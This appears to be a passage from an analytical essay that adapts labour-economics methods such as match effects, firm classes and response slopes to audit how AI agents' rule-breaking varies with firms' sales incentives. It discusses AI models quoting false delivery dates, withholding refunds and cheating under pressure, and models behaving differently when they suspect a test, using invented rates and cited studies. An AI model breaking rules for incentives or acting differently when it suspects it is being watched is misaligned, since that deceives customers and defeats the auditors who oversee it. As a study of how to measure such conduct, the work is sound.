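Random assignment would remove the selection. In the draft, Jackson notes that a direct test would need random assignment of teachers to schools, which nobody had tried. This is much easier with AI, because an experimenter can run all five models at all 200 firms. At 500 runs per pairing, that would take 500,000 runs, fewer than Järviniemi and colleagues collected. Real firms could send a random share of their tasks to each model for a fixed period. They would have to continue even if one model started badly, because the selection would return if they could stop early.

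Even with random assignment, the firms that agree to take part may be unusually careful, so the results may not hold for others. Also, a firm that has spent a year adjusting its prompts to model A will probably find A a better fit than a newly installed model B. That match effect is real, but it comes from the firm's past choice of A and might disappear if the firm spent a year on B. An experimenter could check this by giving the firm equal time to write prompts for each model.

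### Pairings that nobody has tried

A match effect describes one pairing and doesn't help predict any other. If nobody has run model B at a third firm, the data contain no information about B's match effect there. The random estimator estimates it as zero, so the prediction for that pairing is the same as the additive one.

The estimated variance shows how far off the prediction could be. With a match variance of 25, an additive prediction of 20% has a likely range of about 10 to 30%, even if the analyst knows the model and firm effects exactly. That range could help an insurer set a premium, but it wouldn't tell the firm's owner whether B is a good choice. If the variance was estimated from pairings that firms chose to keep, the true range is probably wider.

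Measured characteristics might help to predict new match effects, but in Jackson's study, experience, licenses, the type of town, the mix of students and similar characteristics together explained only about 2% of the variation in match effects.

For AI models, treating every match effect as unrelated to the others probably wastes information. If B breaks rules far more often under strong sales pressure, its match effects will tend to be positive at every firm that applies such pressure, and results from fifty of those firms should help predict its match effect at the next one. The random estimator ignores this pattern because it assumes that match effects are independent. Sant'Anna (2024), in *Gender Differences in Comparative Advantage Matches*, considers it infeasible to estimate a separate term for every pairing in Brazilian wage records, and instead sorts workers and firms into groups,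 so that the estimate for an unobserved pairing can draw on similar ones.

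## Grouping firms into classes

If fifty firms put similar sales pressure on their agents, an analyst can pool them into one firm class and assume that each AI model behaves the same way at all of them. This approach falls between giving each firm a single effect, as the additive specification does, and giving every pairing its own match effect. With five AI models, 200 firms and three classes, the analyst estimates 15 averages instead of 1,000. Seven numbers describe the additive part (the overall average, four gaps between AI models and two gaps between classes). The other eight describe interactions, which can take any form, whereas Tukey's term allows only one form.

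Pooling also makes better use of the data when each firm has few records. If each firm has used only two AI models, the 400 observed pairings provide about 27 for each of the 15 averages. The main difficulty is deciding which firms belong in the same class.

In *A Distributional Framework for Matched Employer Employee Data*, Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2018) developed a method that sorts firms into classes by what their workers earn, then estimates how much each type of worker earns in each class.

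### Sorting firms by their earnings

Two firms can have the same average pay but very different spreads, so Bonhomme and colleagues compare whole distributions. For each firm j, they calculate the share of workers who earn less than each of 20 amounts. A standard algorithm called k-means then looks for the grouping that minimizes

$$\sum_j n_j \sum_y \left(F_j(y) - H_{k(j)}(y)\right)^2$$

where F is the firm's share of workers earning less than y, H is the average share in the firm's class, and n is the firm's number of workers. The algorithm starts from a random guess, moves every firm to the class whose average curve is closest to its own, recalculates the averages, and repeats until no firm moves. Because the result can depend on the starting guess, the economists used 10,000 of them.

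The analyst has to choose the number of classes. Ten classes captured 89% of the variation in average log earnings between Swedish firms.

### Estimating worker types from movers

A firm may have hundreds of workers, but the records contain only a few observations of each worker, too few to sort workers reliably one at a time. Bonhomme and colleagues instead assume that each worker belongs to one of six hidden types. For each pairing of type and class, they model log earnings as a normal curve with its own average and spread. They place no restrictions on how the 60 averages differ, so one type can gain a lot from a high-paying class while another gains nothing.

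As in the additive regression, the evidence comes from movers, who provide earnings for the same type in two classes. For workers who move from class k to class k′, the method assumes that

$$\Pr(Y_1 \le y_1,\, Y_2 \le y_2) = \sum_{\alpha} p_{kk'}(\alpha)\, F_{k\alpha}(y_1)\, F_{k'\alpha}(y_2)$$

where Y₁ and Y₂ are log earnings before and after the move, p is the share of type α among these movers, and each F is the earnings curve for one type in one class. Statisticians call this a mixture. The computer alternates between estimating how likely each mover is to belong to each type and updating the curves to fit those probabilities. With the curves fixed, it then uses all the workers, including those who never moved, to estimate how common each type is in each class.

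A simpler version shows how movers reveal an interaction. Suppose log earnings are a(k) + b(k)α, so that differences between workers count for more in classes with a larger b. These averages are invented:

| Average log earnings | In the low-paying class | In the high-paying class |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who moved up | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| Workers who moved down | 9.8 | 10.2 |

The two groups of movers differ by 0.2 in the low-paying class and by 0.1 in the high-paying one, so b is half as large in the high-paying class. This comparison is a double difference. If the groups had the same average ability, both gaps would be zero and the data would contain no information about b.

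The full mixture also requires workers of every type to move between the classes, and the mix of types to differ from one route to another. Wage data may not satisfy either condition, but an experimenter with AI models can run every model in every class, and so doesn't need movers.

### Nearly additive wages in Sweden

The Swedish data cover men in private-sector jobs in 2002 and 2004. Bonhomme and colleagues formed the classes from about 600,000 men who stayed at the same firm, across 43,826 firms. The evidence on interactions comes from men who changed firms, and there were only about 3.3% as many of them.

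Log earnings were close to additive. An additive model of worker types and firm classes explained 74.8% of the variation, and a model with a separate average for each of the 60 pairings explained 75.8%. This is better evidence of additivity than the small rise in R² in the German data, because each worker type appears in many classes, so a close additive fit isn't guaranteed by construction. But the comparison gives most weight to common pairings. The lowest-paid types rarely work in the highest-paying classes, so even a large interaction there would barely raise the R².

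The interaction that did appear involved those lower-paid types, who gained the most from working in a higher-paying class. To measure its importance, Bonhomme and colleagues simulated assigning workers to firms at random. If worker and firm effects were additive, average log earnings would stay the same, because each worker and each firm would contribute the same amount in any pairing. In the simulation, average log earnings rose about 0.5%. The 10th percentile rose about 2.6% and the 90th fell 1.2%, so the distribution changed more than the average. The simulation held pay in each pairing fixed, although real firms would probably change their pay if their workforce changed that much.

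The mixture also assumes that pay doesn't influence who changes jobs, but in the three lowest-paying classes, 3.4% of workers who earned unusually little for their type and class changed jobs, compared with 2.2% of all workers. Bonhomme and colleagues therefore estimated a second version that let pay affect moves and let a previous employer affect later pay. Interactions again added little, raising the R² from 77.9% to 78.5%. The gain from random assignment fell to about 0.3%, no longer distinguishable from zero.

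An interaction can explain little of the total variation and still matter for a particular comparison. Sant'Anna extended the same method to the gender wage gap in Brazil. In a simulated labor market without interactions, the gap in average log hourly wages shrank by about 17%, from 0.24 to 0.20. Among managers, interactions accounted for as much as a third of the gap.

### Surgeons and hospitals

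Interactions can also be much larger when the outcome is performance rather than pay. Mourot (2024), in *Should Top Surgeons Practice at Top Hospitals?*, studied heart bypass operations on 111,059 American Medicare patients, about 5% of whom died within 30 days. Many heart surgeons are independent and operate at several hospitals in the same year, much as several firms can run the same AI model. Almost 40% of the 2,911 surgeons in the data operated at more than one hospital, including some who had changed jobs.

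The typical surgeon had about 40 operations in the data, too few to judge most surgeons individually because deaths are rare. Mourot used k-means to sort both surgeons and hospitals into five groups by their patients' survival, after adjusting for age and illness. The groups captured 84% of the variation in survival between individual surgeons and 84% of the variation between hospitals.

The best surgeons' patients tended to survive at any hospital, while the weakest surgeons' patients did much better at good hospitals. Mourot's explanation is that good surgeons cause fewer complications and good hospitals are better at saving patients who have them. Mourot cites a study by Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick in which complications after bypass surgery were nearly as common at low-mortality hospitals (21%) as at high-mortality ones (24%). But 6% of patients with complications died at the low-mortality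 hospitals, compared with 19% at the high-mortality ones.

When Mourot left out the interactions, hospitals accounted for only about 10% of the explained variation in survival, which understates how much they matter to the weakest surgeons' patients. Good surgeons tended to work at good hospitals, where their skill made the least difference. In simulations, assigning surgeons at random reduced deaths by 6%. Sending the weakest surgeons to the best hospitals reduced deaths by 20%, or about 800 a year among Medicare patients. More than half of that gain was possible without moving any surgeon to another region. These figures assume that surgeons and hospitals would perform as before in their new pairings.

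Mourot notes that the results rule out additivity in survival rates but are consistent with additivity in log-odds, because nearly all patients survive. The interaction may therefore disappear when survival is measured in log-odds, but the number of deaths depends on the rates.

Reassigning AI models among firms is less useful than reassigning surgeons among hospitals, because every firm can run the best model at the same time, while a good surgeon who moves to one hospital is no longer available to another. Reassigning models matters mainly when the safest one is too expensive or not capable enough to use everywhere.

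### Classes for AI agents

With only a few AI models, each with thousands of runs, an analyst can treat each model separately instead of assigning it to a hidden type. Only the firms need grouping. The next table uses the earlier invented rates for models A to E under weak and strong pressure and adds a class of firms with moderate pressure.

| Rule-breaking, % of audited tasks | Class 1 (weak pressure) | Class 2 (moderate) | Class 3 (strong) |
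|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 45 |
| C | 20 | 27 | 36 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| E | 10 | 22 | 40 |

Suppose a new firm has run A and C, with rates of 19% and 37%, and is thinking of switching to B. To find the firm's class, we square the gap between each rate and the class average for that model, then add the squares. The totals are 370 (9² + 17²) for class 1, 125 (5² + 10²) for class 2, and 2 (1² + 1²) for class 3. Class 3 has the smallest total, so we put the firm there and predict a rate of 45% for B.

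The additive specification instead predicts a rate of 28.5% for B at the new firm. With equal numbers of firms in each class, B's average rate is 21.7%, half a point above the average for A and C together, and the specification adds that half point to the 28% that A and C average at the new firm. An owner who relied on this prediction would expect B to do about as well as the two models already in use, but B would actually do worse than both.

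Adding a random match effect wouldn't change the additive prediction. The class prediction differs from the additive one because it uses results from other strong-pressure firms that have already run model B. It is accurate only to the extent that B behaves at this firm as it did at those.

### Firms that look alike for different reasons

The simplest approach, copying the wage method and grouping firms by their overall rates of rule-breaking, can put firms that affect models differently in the same class. A strong-pressure firm that runs only model A has a rate of 20%, and so does a weak-pressure firm that runs only model C, so k-means would group them together. If both switched to model B, the strong-pressure firm's rate would rise to 45% and the weak-pressure firm's would fall to 5%.

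Bonhomme and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with wages. A generous firm with less able workers can have the same earnings distribution as a stingy firm with more able ones. Wage data reduce the problem somewhat, because two distributions with the same average usually differ in shape. A yes-or-no measure of rule-breaking gives only a rate, so an auditor who wants a similar advantage has to record more, such as the size of each wrongful charge.

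Mourot's hospital data could have had the same problem. If the best surgeons had worked at the worst hospitals, good and bad hospitals might have had similar survival rates, and k-means would have grouped them together. In Mourot's simulations, the method recovered the true quality of surgeons and hospitals well when good surgeons worked at good hospitals, but misclassified many of both when good surgeons worked at bad hospitals. A similar mismatch could easily arise among firms that use AI, since a firm with harsh incentives has good reason to buy the most cautious model available.

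The remedy is to compare each AI model only with itself across firms. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2022), in *Discretizing Unobserved Heterogeneity*, show that analysts can group units by how outcomes behave at a given value of another variable, so the grouping doesn't have to include whatever else influences that variable. Here that variable is the choice of AI model. The analyst compares model B's rate at one firm with its rate at another, so the reasons some firms bought B no longer matter.

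An experiment can use the same AI model as a probe at every firm. A sensitive model makes a better probe than a well-behaved one. Suppose an auditor runs 100 tasks at each strong-pressure firm. With A as the probe, the line between classes 2 and 3 is 17%, halfway between their averages, and chance would put about 23% of these firms in the wrong class. With B, the line is 30%, three standard errors below B's true rate of 45% there, so mistakes would be very rare.

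But B can reveal only the differences between firms that affect B. The 2022 paper requires that any two units with the same true value on the grouping measure also match in every way that affects the outcome. In the UK study, irrelevant text had opposite effects on Anthropic's and Meta's models. An Anthropic probe might therefore behave the same way at two firms, one with strong pressure and little irrelevant text and the other with weaker pressure and a lot of it, while a Meta model behaved very differently at the two. Using probes from several developers would reduce this risk.

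Another option is to group firms by the incentives an auditor can see, such as the share of revenue tied to sales targets and the frequency of audits. Bakirov, Del Prato and Zacchia (2026), in *TWICE*, take a similar approach to wages because they think grouping by earnings can confuse a firm's pay policy with the makeup of its workforce. They use a decision tree, which splits firms step by step on traits such as size, productivity and sector, so they can classify a firm that has no earnings records. Similarly, a regulator could classify a firm before it had deployed any AI agents.

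The tree doesn't completely remove the confusion. Bakirov and colleagues choose the splits that best predict a firm's average wage, so a trait that correlates with having better-educated workers can still define a class. An AI auditor could avoid this by fixing the splits in advance or by choosing them to predict one probe's behavior.

Visible traits also miss many differences between firms. In Portuguese records, the classes explained only about 25% of the variation in the firm effects from an additive regression, although Bakirov and colleagues think much of the rest is estimation error. Two firms with identical written targets can differ in how their managers react to a missed target, and a probe could detect that difference if the reaction reached the agents. It therefore makes sense to group firms by their stated incentives and then check whether a probe behaves similarly across the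 firms in each class.

### Differences within a class

Even with the right measure, firms in the same class can differ widely. The ten Swedish classes captured 89% of the variation between firms in log earnings, but only 18% in value added per worker. A grouping that works for one outcome may work badly for another, so classes built from false delivery dates may not predict withheld refunds.

In the Swedish study, Bonhomme and colleagues assumed that firms fall into a fixed number of classes. If that is true and each firm has enough workers, the chance of misclassifying any firm becomes negligible, and later calculations can treat the classes as known. In the 2022 paper, they dropped this assumption and used groups to approximate firms that vary continuously. *Interactive, Grouped and Non-separable Fixed Effects* (2025), a guide for practitioners, describes the two errors that result. Classification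 noise occurs when limited data on each unit lead to some being put in the wrong group, and approximation error comes from treating different units as identical.

Adding classes reduces the approximation error, but too many classes will fit noise. Suppose B's true rate is 20% at all 200 firms, and an auditor runs 100 tasks at each. If the auditor sorts the firms into three classes with k-means, the classes will have average rates of about 15, 20 and 25%, although the firms are identical. The auditor can detect this mistake by forming the classes from half of the tasks and calculating their average rates from the other half. Those averages would all be near 20%.

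Bonhomme and colleagues suggest using the fewest classes that keep the spread within classes no larger than the measurement noise. For the identical firms, this rule would give one or two classes. If B's true rate were instead spread evenly between 5% and 45%, it would give three or four classes with 100 tasks per firm and about a dozen with 2,000. The rule keeps the approximation error from dominating, but classification noise can still bias the results, much as it does when each firm has its own effect. This bias shrinks as the number of observations per firm grows.

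The number of classes needed also depends on how many ways firms differ. If they differ only in sales pressure, doubling the number of classes cuts the average squared approximation error to about a quarter. If they differ independently in sales pressure and audits, doubling only halves it. *Inference after discretizing time-varying unobserved heterogeneity* (2024) also requires the number of clusters to grow at a rate that depends on the number of dimensions. To match the detail of 12 classes in one dimension, an analyst would need about 12 × 12 = 144 classes in two. With five AI models, that makes 720 averages, not far short of the 1,000 that grouping was meant to avoid.

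The data also limit how many classes an analyst can use. Mourot chose five groups of surgeons and five of hospitals because that was the largest equal number for which every pairing had some patients. With AI, an experimenter can collect data for any missing pairing, but an analyst who relies on firms' own records may find that no strong-pressure firm has ever used D.

Classes therefore work best when firms differ mainly in one or two ways that affect every AI model. That is a substantial assumption, because AI models responded very differently to some factors in the UK study. When Bonhomme and colleagues allowed firms within a class to differ, their main Swedish estimates stayed similar, but nobody has shown that the same would hold for AI agents.

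An analyst can also keep match effects for the differences that remain within a class, and shrink each firm's rate toward the class average. Suppose B breaks the rules in 12 of its first 20 tasks at a strong-pressure firm, a rate of 60%, when the class average is 45%. If match effects within the class have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the estimate keeps about 17% of the 15-point gap and is about 47.5%. With so few tasks, most of the information comes from other firms in the class. Misclassifying a firm matters less as its own record grows.

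## Whether sensitivity to incentives is itself a disposition

Model B breaks the rules in 5% of tasks under weak sales pressure, 15% under moderate pressure and 45% under strong pressure. No single rate describes B's honesty, but the steep rise may itself be a lasting feature of B, as a short temper can be a lasting feature of someone who is calm most of the day. The argument for this view has three premises:

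1. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a given way under given conditions.
2. An AI model's response function, the rule that gives its behavior at each level of an incentive, is stable.
3. The response function belongs to the AI model and not to the pairing of model and firm.

If all three are true, incentive sensitivity, the slope of the response function, is a disposition of the AI model. A regulator could measure it once for each model and use it to predict the model's conduct at firms that nobody has audited. If the response function instead depends on the combination of model and firm, model B's slope at one firm is a poor guide to its slope at another, and someone has to test B at both.

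### What a disposition is

A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. In the simplest analysis described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. Gilbert Ryle endorsed this analysis in 1949. A tendency that appears only under strong pressure therefore counts as a disposition as much as one that appears everywhere, so a model can be disposed to break rules under strong sales pressure just as a glass is disposed to break when struck.

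Ryle also thought that one disposition can show itself in many ways. A fragile object may break when someone strikes, twists or shakes it, and philosophers call such dispositions multi-track. Incentive sensitivity would be multi-track if the AI models that respond most to a bonus also respond most to threats and deadlines. If they don't, the analysis needs a separate slope for each incentive.

The simple analysis has well-known counterexamples, and each has a practical counterpart for AI. A glass in protective packing wouldn't break if struck, but most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say the packing masks the disposition. Similarly, a filter that blocks false delivery dates before customers see them would mask B's tendency to quote them, and the false dates would reach customers if the firm removed the filter.

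A fink is a device that changes the disposition itself at the moment of testing. In one standard example, it senses that someone is about to touch a live wire and makes the wire dead. A firm's software could similarly send high-pressure tasks to a more cautious AI model. An auditor who applied strong pressure would then find few violations but learn nothing about B.

The philosopher David Lewis revised the analysis in 1997 to require a property inside the thing that would cause the behavior if it were kept for long enough. This deals with finks, though many philosophers doubt that it deals with masks. For an AI model, the obvious candidate for this property is its weights, the numbers set during training. Every firm that runs the same version runs the same weights, so an auditor who wants to learn about the model itself should test it without the firm's filters and routing.

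An AI model that suspects a test is a harder case, because the interference comes from the model itself. Philosophers disagree about whether a thing's own nature can mask or remove one of its dispositions. An auditor can avoid the dispute by including in the condition whether the model suspects a test. For example, B may be disposed to cheat under pressure only when it doesn't suspect one. Its disposition in that situation is the only one that matters much to B's customers, and it is harder to measure than its disposition when it suspects a test.

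### The objection that anything would count

If every conditional tendency counts as a disposition, the conclusion may be trivially true. Whatever B does at a thousand firms, we could list its rate at each one and call the list a disposition. The list might be stable, but it would only be another name for the match effects.

Philosophers face a similar difficulty when they add "under standard conditions" to the analysis to exclude masks and finks. According to the encyclopedia, critics think this may reduce the claim to "the glass would break if struck, unless it didn't."

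I think a response function should count as a disposition only if a few numbers, estimated in some environments, predict the model's behavior in others.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show what meeting this demand can look like. They give each AI model one number, θ, for a propensity such as risk aversion, and give each task a lower and an upper limit. The chance of success is

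$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, b_l and b_u are the two limits, a sets how sharp they are, and A scales the peak to 1. A model succeeds when its propensity lies between the limits. Suppose a model prefers red objects and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does.

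Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks. This is encouraging, but they had pushed the models toward one extreme or the other, and θ describes a model's level of a propensity rather than how much an incentive changes its behavior. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), extends the approach to more propensities.

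### A level and a slope

Plant breeders have long used a description that includes both. Finlay and Wilkinson (1963), in *The analysis of adaptation in a plant-breeding programme*, studied 277 varieties of barley over several seasons at three sites in South Australia. They measured the quality of each site and season by the average yield of all the varieties there, then fitted a line for each variety, showing how its own yield rose with that average. For AI models, the same specification is

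$$y_{mf} = a_m + b_m E_f + \varepsilon_{mf}$$

where E is the strength of the incentive at firm f, measured from the average firm. The level, a, is the model's rate of rule-breaking at an average firm, and the slope, b, is its incentive sensitivity.

Under this specification, the double difference between models A and B at firms 1 and 2 is

$$\Delta = (b_A - b_B)(E_1 - E_2)$$

because the levels cancel. If the slopes are equal, the double difference is zero for every pair of firms, and bE is simply a firm effect. The additive specification is therefore the special case in which every AI model is equally sensitive to incentives.

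The five invented models from the previous section illustrate this. Their average rates are 10%, 17.4% and 31.2% under weak, moderate and strong pressure, and using those averages as the measure of incentive strength gives these lines:

| AI model | Level, % | Slope | Largest error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.7 | 0.47 | 0.3 |
| B | 21.7 | 1.92 | 2.6 |
| C | 27.7 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| D | 9.7 | 0.47 | 0.3 |
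| E | 24.0 | 1.40 | 1.0 |

A's rate is exactly 5 points higher than D's under all three kinds of pressure, so the two have the same slope. B and D both start at 5% under weak pressure, but B's slope is four times D's. Tukey's form can't represent both of these patterns at once.

With five AI models, giving each its own slope takes only four more parameters than the additive specification, however many firms there are. But the small errors in the table are not evidence for this specification, since a line fitted to three rates can't miss by much. It would be reasonable to call the slopes dispositions if they predicted rates at a fourth kind of firm.

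Measuring incentives by the average rate has two drawbacks. The slopes always average 1, so if every new AI model were twice as sensitive as its predecessor, the slopes would stay the same. The average also rises for reasons unrelated to incentives, such as confusing instructions, so a model that handles them badly would look sensitive to incentives. An experimenter can avoid both problems by setting the size of a bonus and using it as E.

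The slope also depends on the scale, since C's is steeper than A's in percentage points but not in log-odds. A straight line in rates also eventually predicts impossible values. For example, B's line predicts a negative rate at firms where the average rate is below about 8%.

### Stability in people

Psychologists argued for decades about whether people have stable tendencies at all. The debate grew out of Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, which he looks back on in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004). Contrary to what researchers had assumed, people ranked on a trait such as conscientiousness mostly did not stay in roughly the same order from one situation to another. In a 1929 study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, Theodore Newcomb found an average correlation between situations of only about 0.14 for behavior related to extraversion.

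The usual reply was to average over many situations. If every pair of Newcomb's situations had a correlation of 0.14, a boy's average over 21 of them would correlate at about 0.77 with his average over 21 others, but at only about 0.33 with his behavior in a single new situation. For AI, an average like this could help a regulator who oversees hundreds of firms but be nearly useless to the owner of a single firm.

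Mischel's own answer was that the variation contains a pattern. Two people can be equally aggressive on average, while one bullies those with less power and is friendly to those with more, and the other does the reverse. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes such patterns as if-then profiles, in which a person does X if A happens but Y if B happens.

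Their main evidence is a 1994 study by Shoda, Mischel and Wright. Observers at a summer camp watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each. They recorded how each child behaved in five situations, which were when a peer teased the child or made a friendly approach, and when an adult praised the child, gave a warning or imposed a time-out. The researchers compared each child's behavior with the average for that situation. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than average after an adult's warning, but less so than average when a peer was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive when a peer was friendly.

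To test whether these profiles were stable, the researchers divided each child's records into two sets and correlated the profiles from the two sets. The comparison removes the child's overall level and the average effect of each situation, leaving the interaction. If children and situations had only additive effects, the correlations would average zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk.

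This is good evidence that interactions can be stable features of individuals, though the correlations are modest and the camp was for children with behavior problems. It is weaker evidence for a disposition in the predictive sense, because each profile has five numbers for five situations and the researchers checked it against the same five. However, Mischel and Shoda defined the situations by what happened rather than where. An adult can warn a child in the dining hall or during woodwork, so a profile can apply to places where nobody has observed the child. Researchers may likewise need to classify firms by the incentives they apply rather than by name or industry.

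### Honesty with a price

Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, measured how honesty varies with its cost in money, a response function much closer to the one at issue for AI. They asked 261 students in Zurich to act as a chief executive announcing earnings. True earnings were 31 cents a share, but announcing 35 cents was legal and always paid 1.50 francs. The payment for announcing the truth varied, so honesty cost the student between nothing and 1.20 francs.

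| Price of telling the truth, francs | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth, % | 82.0 | 52.1 | 31.4 | 23.0 | 21.1 |
| Prediction from a line in log-odds, % | 73 | 57 | 40 | 25 | 14 |

The share of truth-tellers fell by more than half as the price of telling the truth rose from 0.30 to 1.20 francs. It would not have changed if everyone either never lied or lied whenever it paid, so many people's honesty depends on how much money it costs them. The last row uses the regression that Gibson and colleagues fitted, with one level and one slope. It captures the direction of the change well but misses the observed shares by up to 9 points, because truth-telling drops sharply at low prices and then levels off.

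The slope also varied between people. The students answered questions about how much they regarded truthfulness as a protected value, one they shouldn't trade for money. Those with higher scores were more honest, and the price affected them less, though it affected even the highest scorers. These differences are the human counterpart of AI models with different slopes.

But the difference in slopes is less well established than the overall fall. A referee showed with simulated data that a similar interaction can appear when the two influences add and some people make mistakes. The students also made all five choices in one questionnaire, so the study can't show whether someone who was sensitive to price there would be sensitive elsewhere. *Preferences for Truth-telling*, which combines data from 90 experiments, concludes that people care about both being honest and being seen as honest. A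 slope measured in private may therefore change when others are watching.

### Stability in AI models

Stability is in one respect easier for AI models than for people, because the weights of a given version don't change and an experimenter can erase the memory of earlier trials. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on repeated, identical decisions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar ratings of the danger, it chose the same level of risk 99.7% of the time. The figure for Grok 4 was 80.3%.

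In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 56 AI models and found that repeatable answers can still be misleading. Good questionnaires include pairs of items that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". If a model answers 4 on a 5-point scale to both, half the difference between the answers is zero, so there is no sign of anxiety. Their average is one point above the middle of the scale, which reveals a bias toward high answers whatever the question.

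This kind of bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between AI models, compared with 9 to 16% of the variation between people. It was smaller in proprietary models but did not disappear. Most of the 56 models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the figures may overstate the problem for the models that firms use as agents.

A similar bias could distort studies of misconduct. Some AI models may be more inclined to act than others. They would look worse when the violation is an action, such as deleting a record, and better when it is a failure to act, such as not reporting a fault. Comparing the same model with and without an incentive removes much of this bias, because a constant tendency to act shifts both rates in the same direction. Slopes are therefore safer to interpret than levels in this respect, provided neither rate is close to 0 or 100%. Experiments should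 still include scenarios in which the incentive favors acting and others in which it favors doing nothing.

### Incentives or cues

Even a perfectly stable slope might not be a response to incentives. An AI model receives a bonus scheme as text, and it may react to the word "bonus" without regard to what earns the bonus. The two explanations make different predictions if the experimenter mentions a bonus that the agent's conduct can't affect. These rates are invented:

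| Rule-breaking, % | No bonus | Bonus whatever the result | Bonus only if sales meet the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model T | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| AI model U | 5 | 28 | 30 |

A study that compared only the first and last columns would give T and U the same slope, even though T responds to what the bonus rewards and U responds mostly to the mention of a bonus. A firm that wanted U to behave well could reword its instructions and keep the bonus scheme. Rewording would do little to change T's behavior, so the firm would have to change what the bonus rewards.

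One factor in the UK study of 23 AI models was whether a violation would achieve anything, which should matter to a model that acts for the sake of results. Järviniemi and colleagues found only small effects, and took this as some evidence that misconduct depends more on prominent features of the story than on what the misconduct would achieve. They add that their scenarios presented this factor more subtly than threats and goal conflicts, and that they don't know whether the models understood it as intended.

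If models respond mainly to cues, their slopes may still be stable, but the slopes will measure sensitivity to wording rather than to the incentives themselves. Two firms with identical bonus schemes could then get different behavior from the same model because one describes its scheme in a sentence and the other in three paragraphs.

### If the slope changes with the task

Sun and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a slope carries over from one task to another. Their six AI models steered a drone through hidden winds, assigned priorities to patients, and invested money. In each task, a model rated the danger from 0 to 100 and took a decision, which the researchers sorted into five categories from cautious to aggressive. For each model and task they fitted

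$$\log\frac{P(Y \le k)}{1 - P(Y \le k)} = \theta_k - \beta x$$

where Y is the category of the decision, x is the danger rating, and β is the slope. They measured the level by the average decision that the fitted curve predicts across all ratings.

The levels carried over well, with five of the six models keeping the same order of caution in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the most aggressive model with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The order of the models by slope, however, changed from task to task. Sun and colleagues suggest that the slope depends partly on the task, for example on how far apart the available options are.

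This counts against the premise that the response function belongs to the AI model, but not decisively. The slopes measure responses to danger, not to bonuses or threats. There were only three tasks, and in the drone task the models rated the danger only after the flight. The slopes are also in log-odds, so if two models shift their decisions equally on average, the one that varies less from trial to trial will have the steeper slope. Some of the changes in order may therefore come from changes in this variation.

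The UK study provides similar evidence, since goal conflict had an especially large effect on the Claude 4.5 models in one of its environments. It seems safer to treat an AI model's incentive sensitivity as specific to the kind of task until someone shows otherwise.

The weights are the same in every task, so the response function belongs to the model if it means the complete rule connecting every possible prompt to the model's behavior. But that rule is the endless list that made the concept of a disposition empty. It is more useful to test whether a slope measured under some prompts holds under others.

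If the slope changes in a regular way, the premise needs only a small amendment. Suppose B's slope is twice as steep whenever its instructions tell it to act without consulting anyone. Adding one number for that instruction would restore the predictions, and B would still have a disposition, with a more detailed condition. If the slope changes unpredictably, each environment requires its own slope, and "sensitivity" becomes another name for the interaction between model and firm.

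Averaging the slopes doesn't fully solve this problem. The encyclopedia describes a proposal by the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that one thing is more disposed to break than another if it would break in a larger proportion of the relevant cases. We could likewise call B more sensitive than A if B's slope is steeper than A's in most environments. That comparison would depend on which environments we consider relevant and how much weight we give each, just as a model effect depends on which firms use the model.

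### A test in new environments

An experiment could settle much of this. It needs perhaps 20 environments that differ in more than wording, such as a pharmacy, a warehouse and a help desk. Each offers an opportunity to break a rule and a bonus that the experimenter can switch on or off, with everything else fixed. The experimenter then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose ten environments at random and run every AI model there with and without the bonus.
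2. Calculate how much each model's rate rises compared with the average rise for the other models.
3. In the other ten environments, run every model without the bonus to find its starting rate.
4. Write down a method for predicting each model's rate with the bonus, then switch the bonus on.

Suppose B's rate rose 2.4 times as much as the other models' rates in the first ten environments. If the others rise by 10 points on average in a new environment, B's slope implies a rise of 24 points, while additivity implies 10. An actual rise of 22 points, rather than 9, would suggest that B's sensitivity had carried over. The experimenter repeats the comparison for every model and environment and checks which method has the smaller squared error.

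Using the other models' average rise allows for the same bonus mattering more in one environment than in another. It also means the test measures differences between AI models, which is what the interaction consists of. To predict conduct at a firm where nobody has run any model with the bonus, an analyst would need a separate measure of how strong the firm's incentives are.

With 200 runs per condition, a rise from 10% to 30% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the noise is manageable, but adding runs wouldn't remove the need to test more environments.

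The experimenter can run a placebo check, like the one that assigned managers to firms where they had never worked, by swapping the estimated slopes among the AI models and repeating the predictions. With five models there are 120 possible assignments. If the slopes are real features of the models, the correct assignment should predict better than nearly all the others.

A model's sensitivity to incentives in some environments might fail to predict its sensitivity in new ones for two reasons. The models may all be equally sensitive, in which case the effects are additive and one slope fits them all. Or the models may differ in every environment without any of them being consistently more sensitive. The experimenter can distinguish these cases by checking whether the models' responses to incentives within each new environment differ by more than noise would explain. Only differences that exceed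 noise and remain unpredictable would count against the idea that the response function belongs to the AI model.

### Following any incentive or having a bad goal

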